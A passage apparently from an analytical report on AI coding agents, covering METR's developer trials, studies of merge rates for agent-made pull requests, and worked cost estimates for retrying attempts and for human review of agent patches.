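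METR began a larger trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both results were statistically compatible with no change. The design had also become less reliable, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot on these tasks, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how large the benefit is today, but the original trial's 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's current effect.

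*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 GitHub pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with about 91% of similar pull requests by people. Of the merged agent-assisted requests, 54.9% went in without further changes, so maintainers accepted about 46% of all the agent-assisted requests exactly as submitted.

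That is a much better result than in METR's maintainer study, where reviewers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. The developers who used Claude Code had chosen suitable tasks and could discard bad patches before anyone else saw them. They could also revise a patch after a reviewer's comment, which METR's agents couldn't do. The work differed too, since these developers often used the agent for documentation, tests and tidying code.

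*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers over 456,000 pull requests from five agents. The agents worked faster than people, but maintainers accepted their pull requests less often, even though the changes were structurally simpler. Both studies describe the agents of 2025, so merge rates for current models could be quite different. Merge rates also leave out the patches that developers threw away, so they can't replace benchmark scores.

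### Retries, review and the cost of a finished task

A resolve rate normally counts one attempt, but someone with a failed patch can run the agent again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a finished task takes 1/p attempts on average. The cost depends heavily on who checks them:

- **cost if a person reviews every attempt = (cost of attempt + cost of review) / p**
- **cost if tests filter out failures first = cost of attempt / p + cost of review**

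Suppose an attempt costs $10 and a developer who earns $90 an hour needs 20 minutes to review it. Doing the task by hand would take the developer two hours and cost $180.

| Success rate per attempt | Person reviews every attempt | Tests filter out failures first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $160 | $70 |
| 50% | $80 | $50 |
| 90% | $44 | $41 |

In this example, an agent that fails three times out of four still saves a lot of money when the team has reliable tests, but barely saves any when people have to read every patch. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% is therefore worth much more to a team without reliable tests.

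Retries help less than the formulas imply when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. On the hard tasks in *SWE-Nexus*, four independent attempts would have raised the average success rate to about 25%, but the actual rate was 10.2%. When tests are unreliable, each retry also gives a wrong patch another chance to pass. If 10% of attempts are right and pass, and another 8.5% are wrong but pass, nearly half of the passing patches will be wrong.

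Many developers will try the agent once and do the work themselves if it fails. This saves money on average only if the success rate is above

**(cost of attempt + cost of review) / cost of doing the task by hand**

For the two-hour task, that is 40/180, or 22%. For a task the developer could finish in 30 minutes, it is 40/45, or 89%. An agent can therefore be worth using on long tasks it usually fails, but waste time on short ones it usually gets right. This may partly explain why METR's developers slowed down in 2025, since they knew their projects well enough to work quickly without help.

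Agents can be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. For the large ports, though, human review could easily have been the bigger expense. Someone reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,950 hours to read Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. At $90 an hour, one careful reading would cost about $175,000, more than the agents did.
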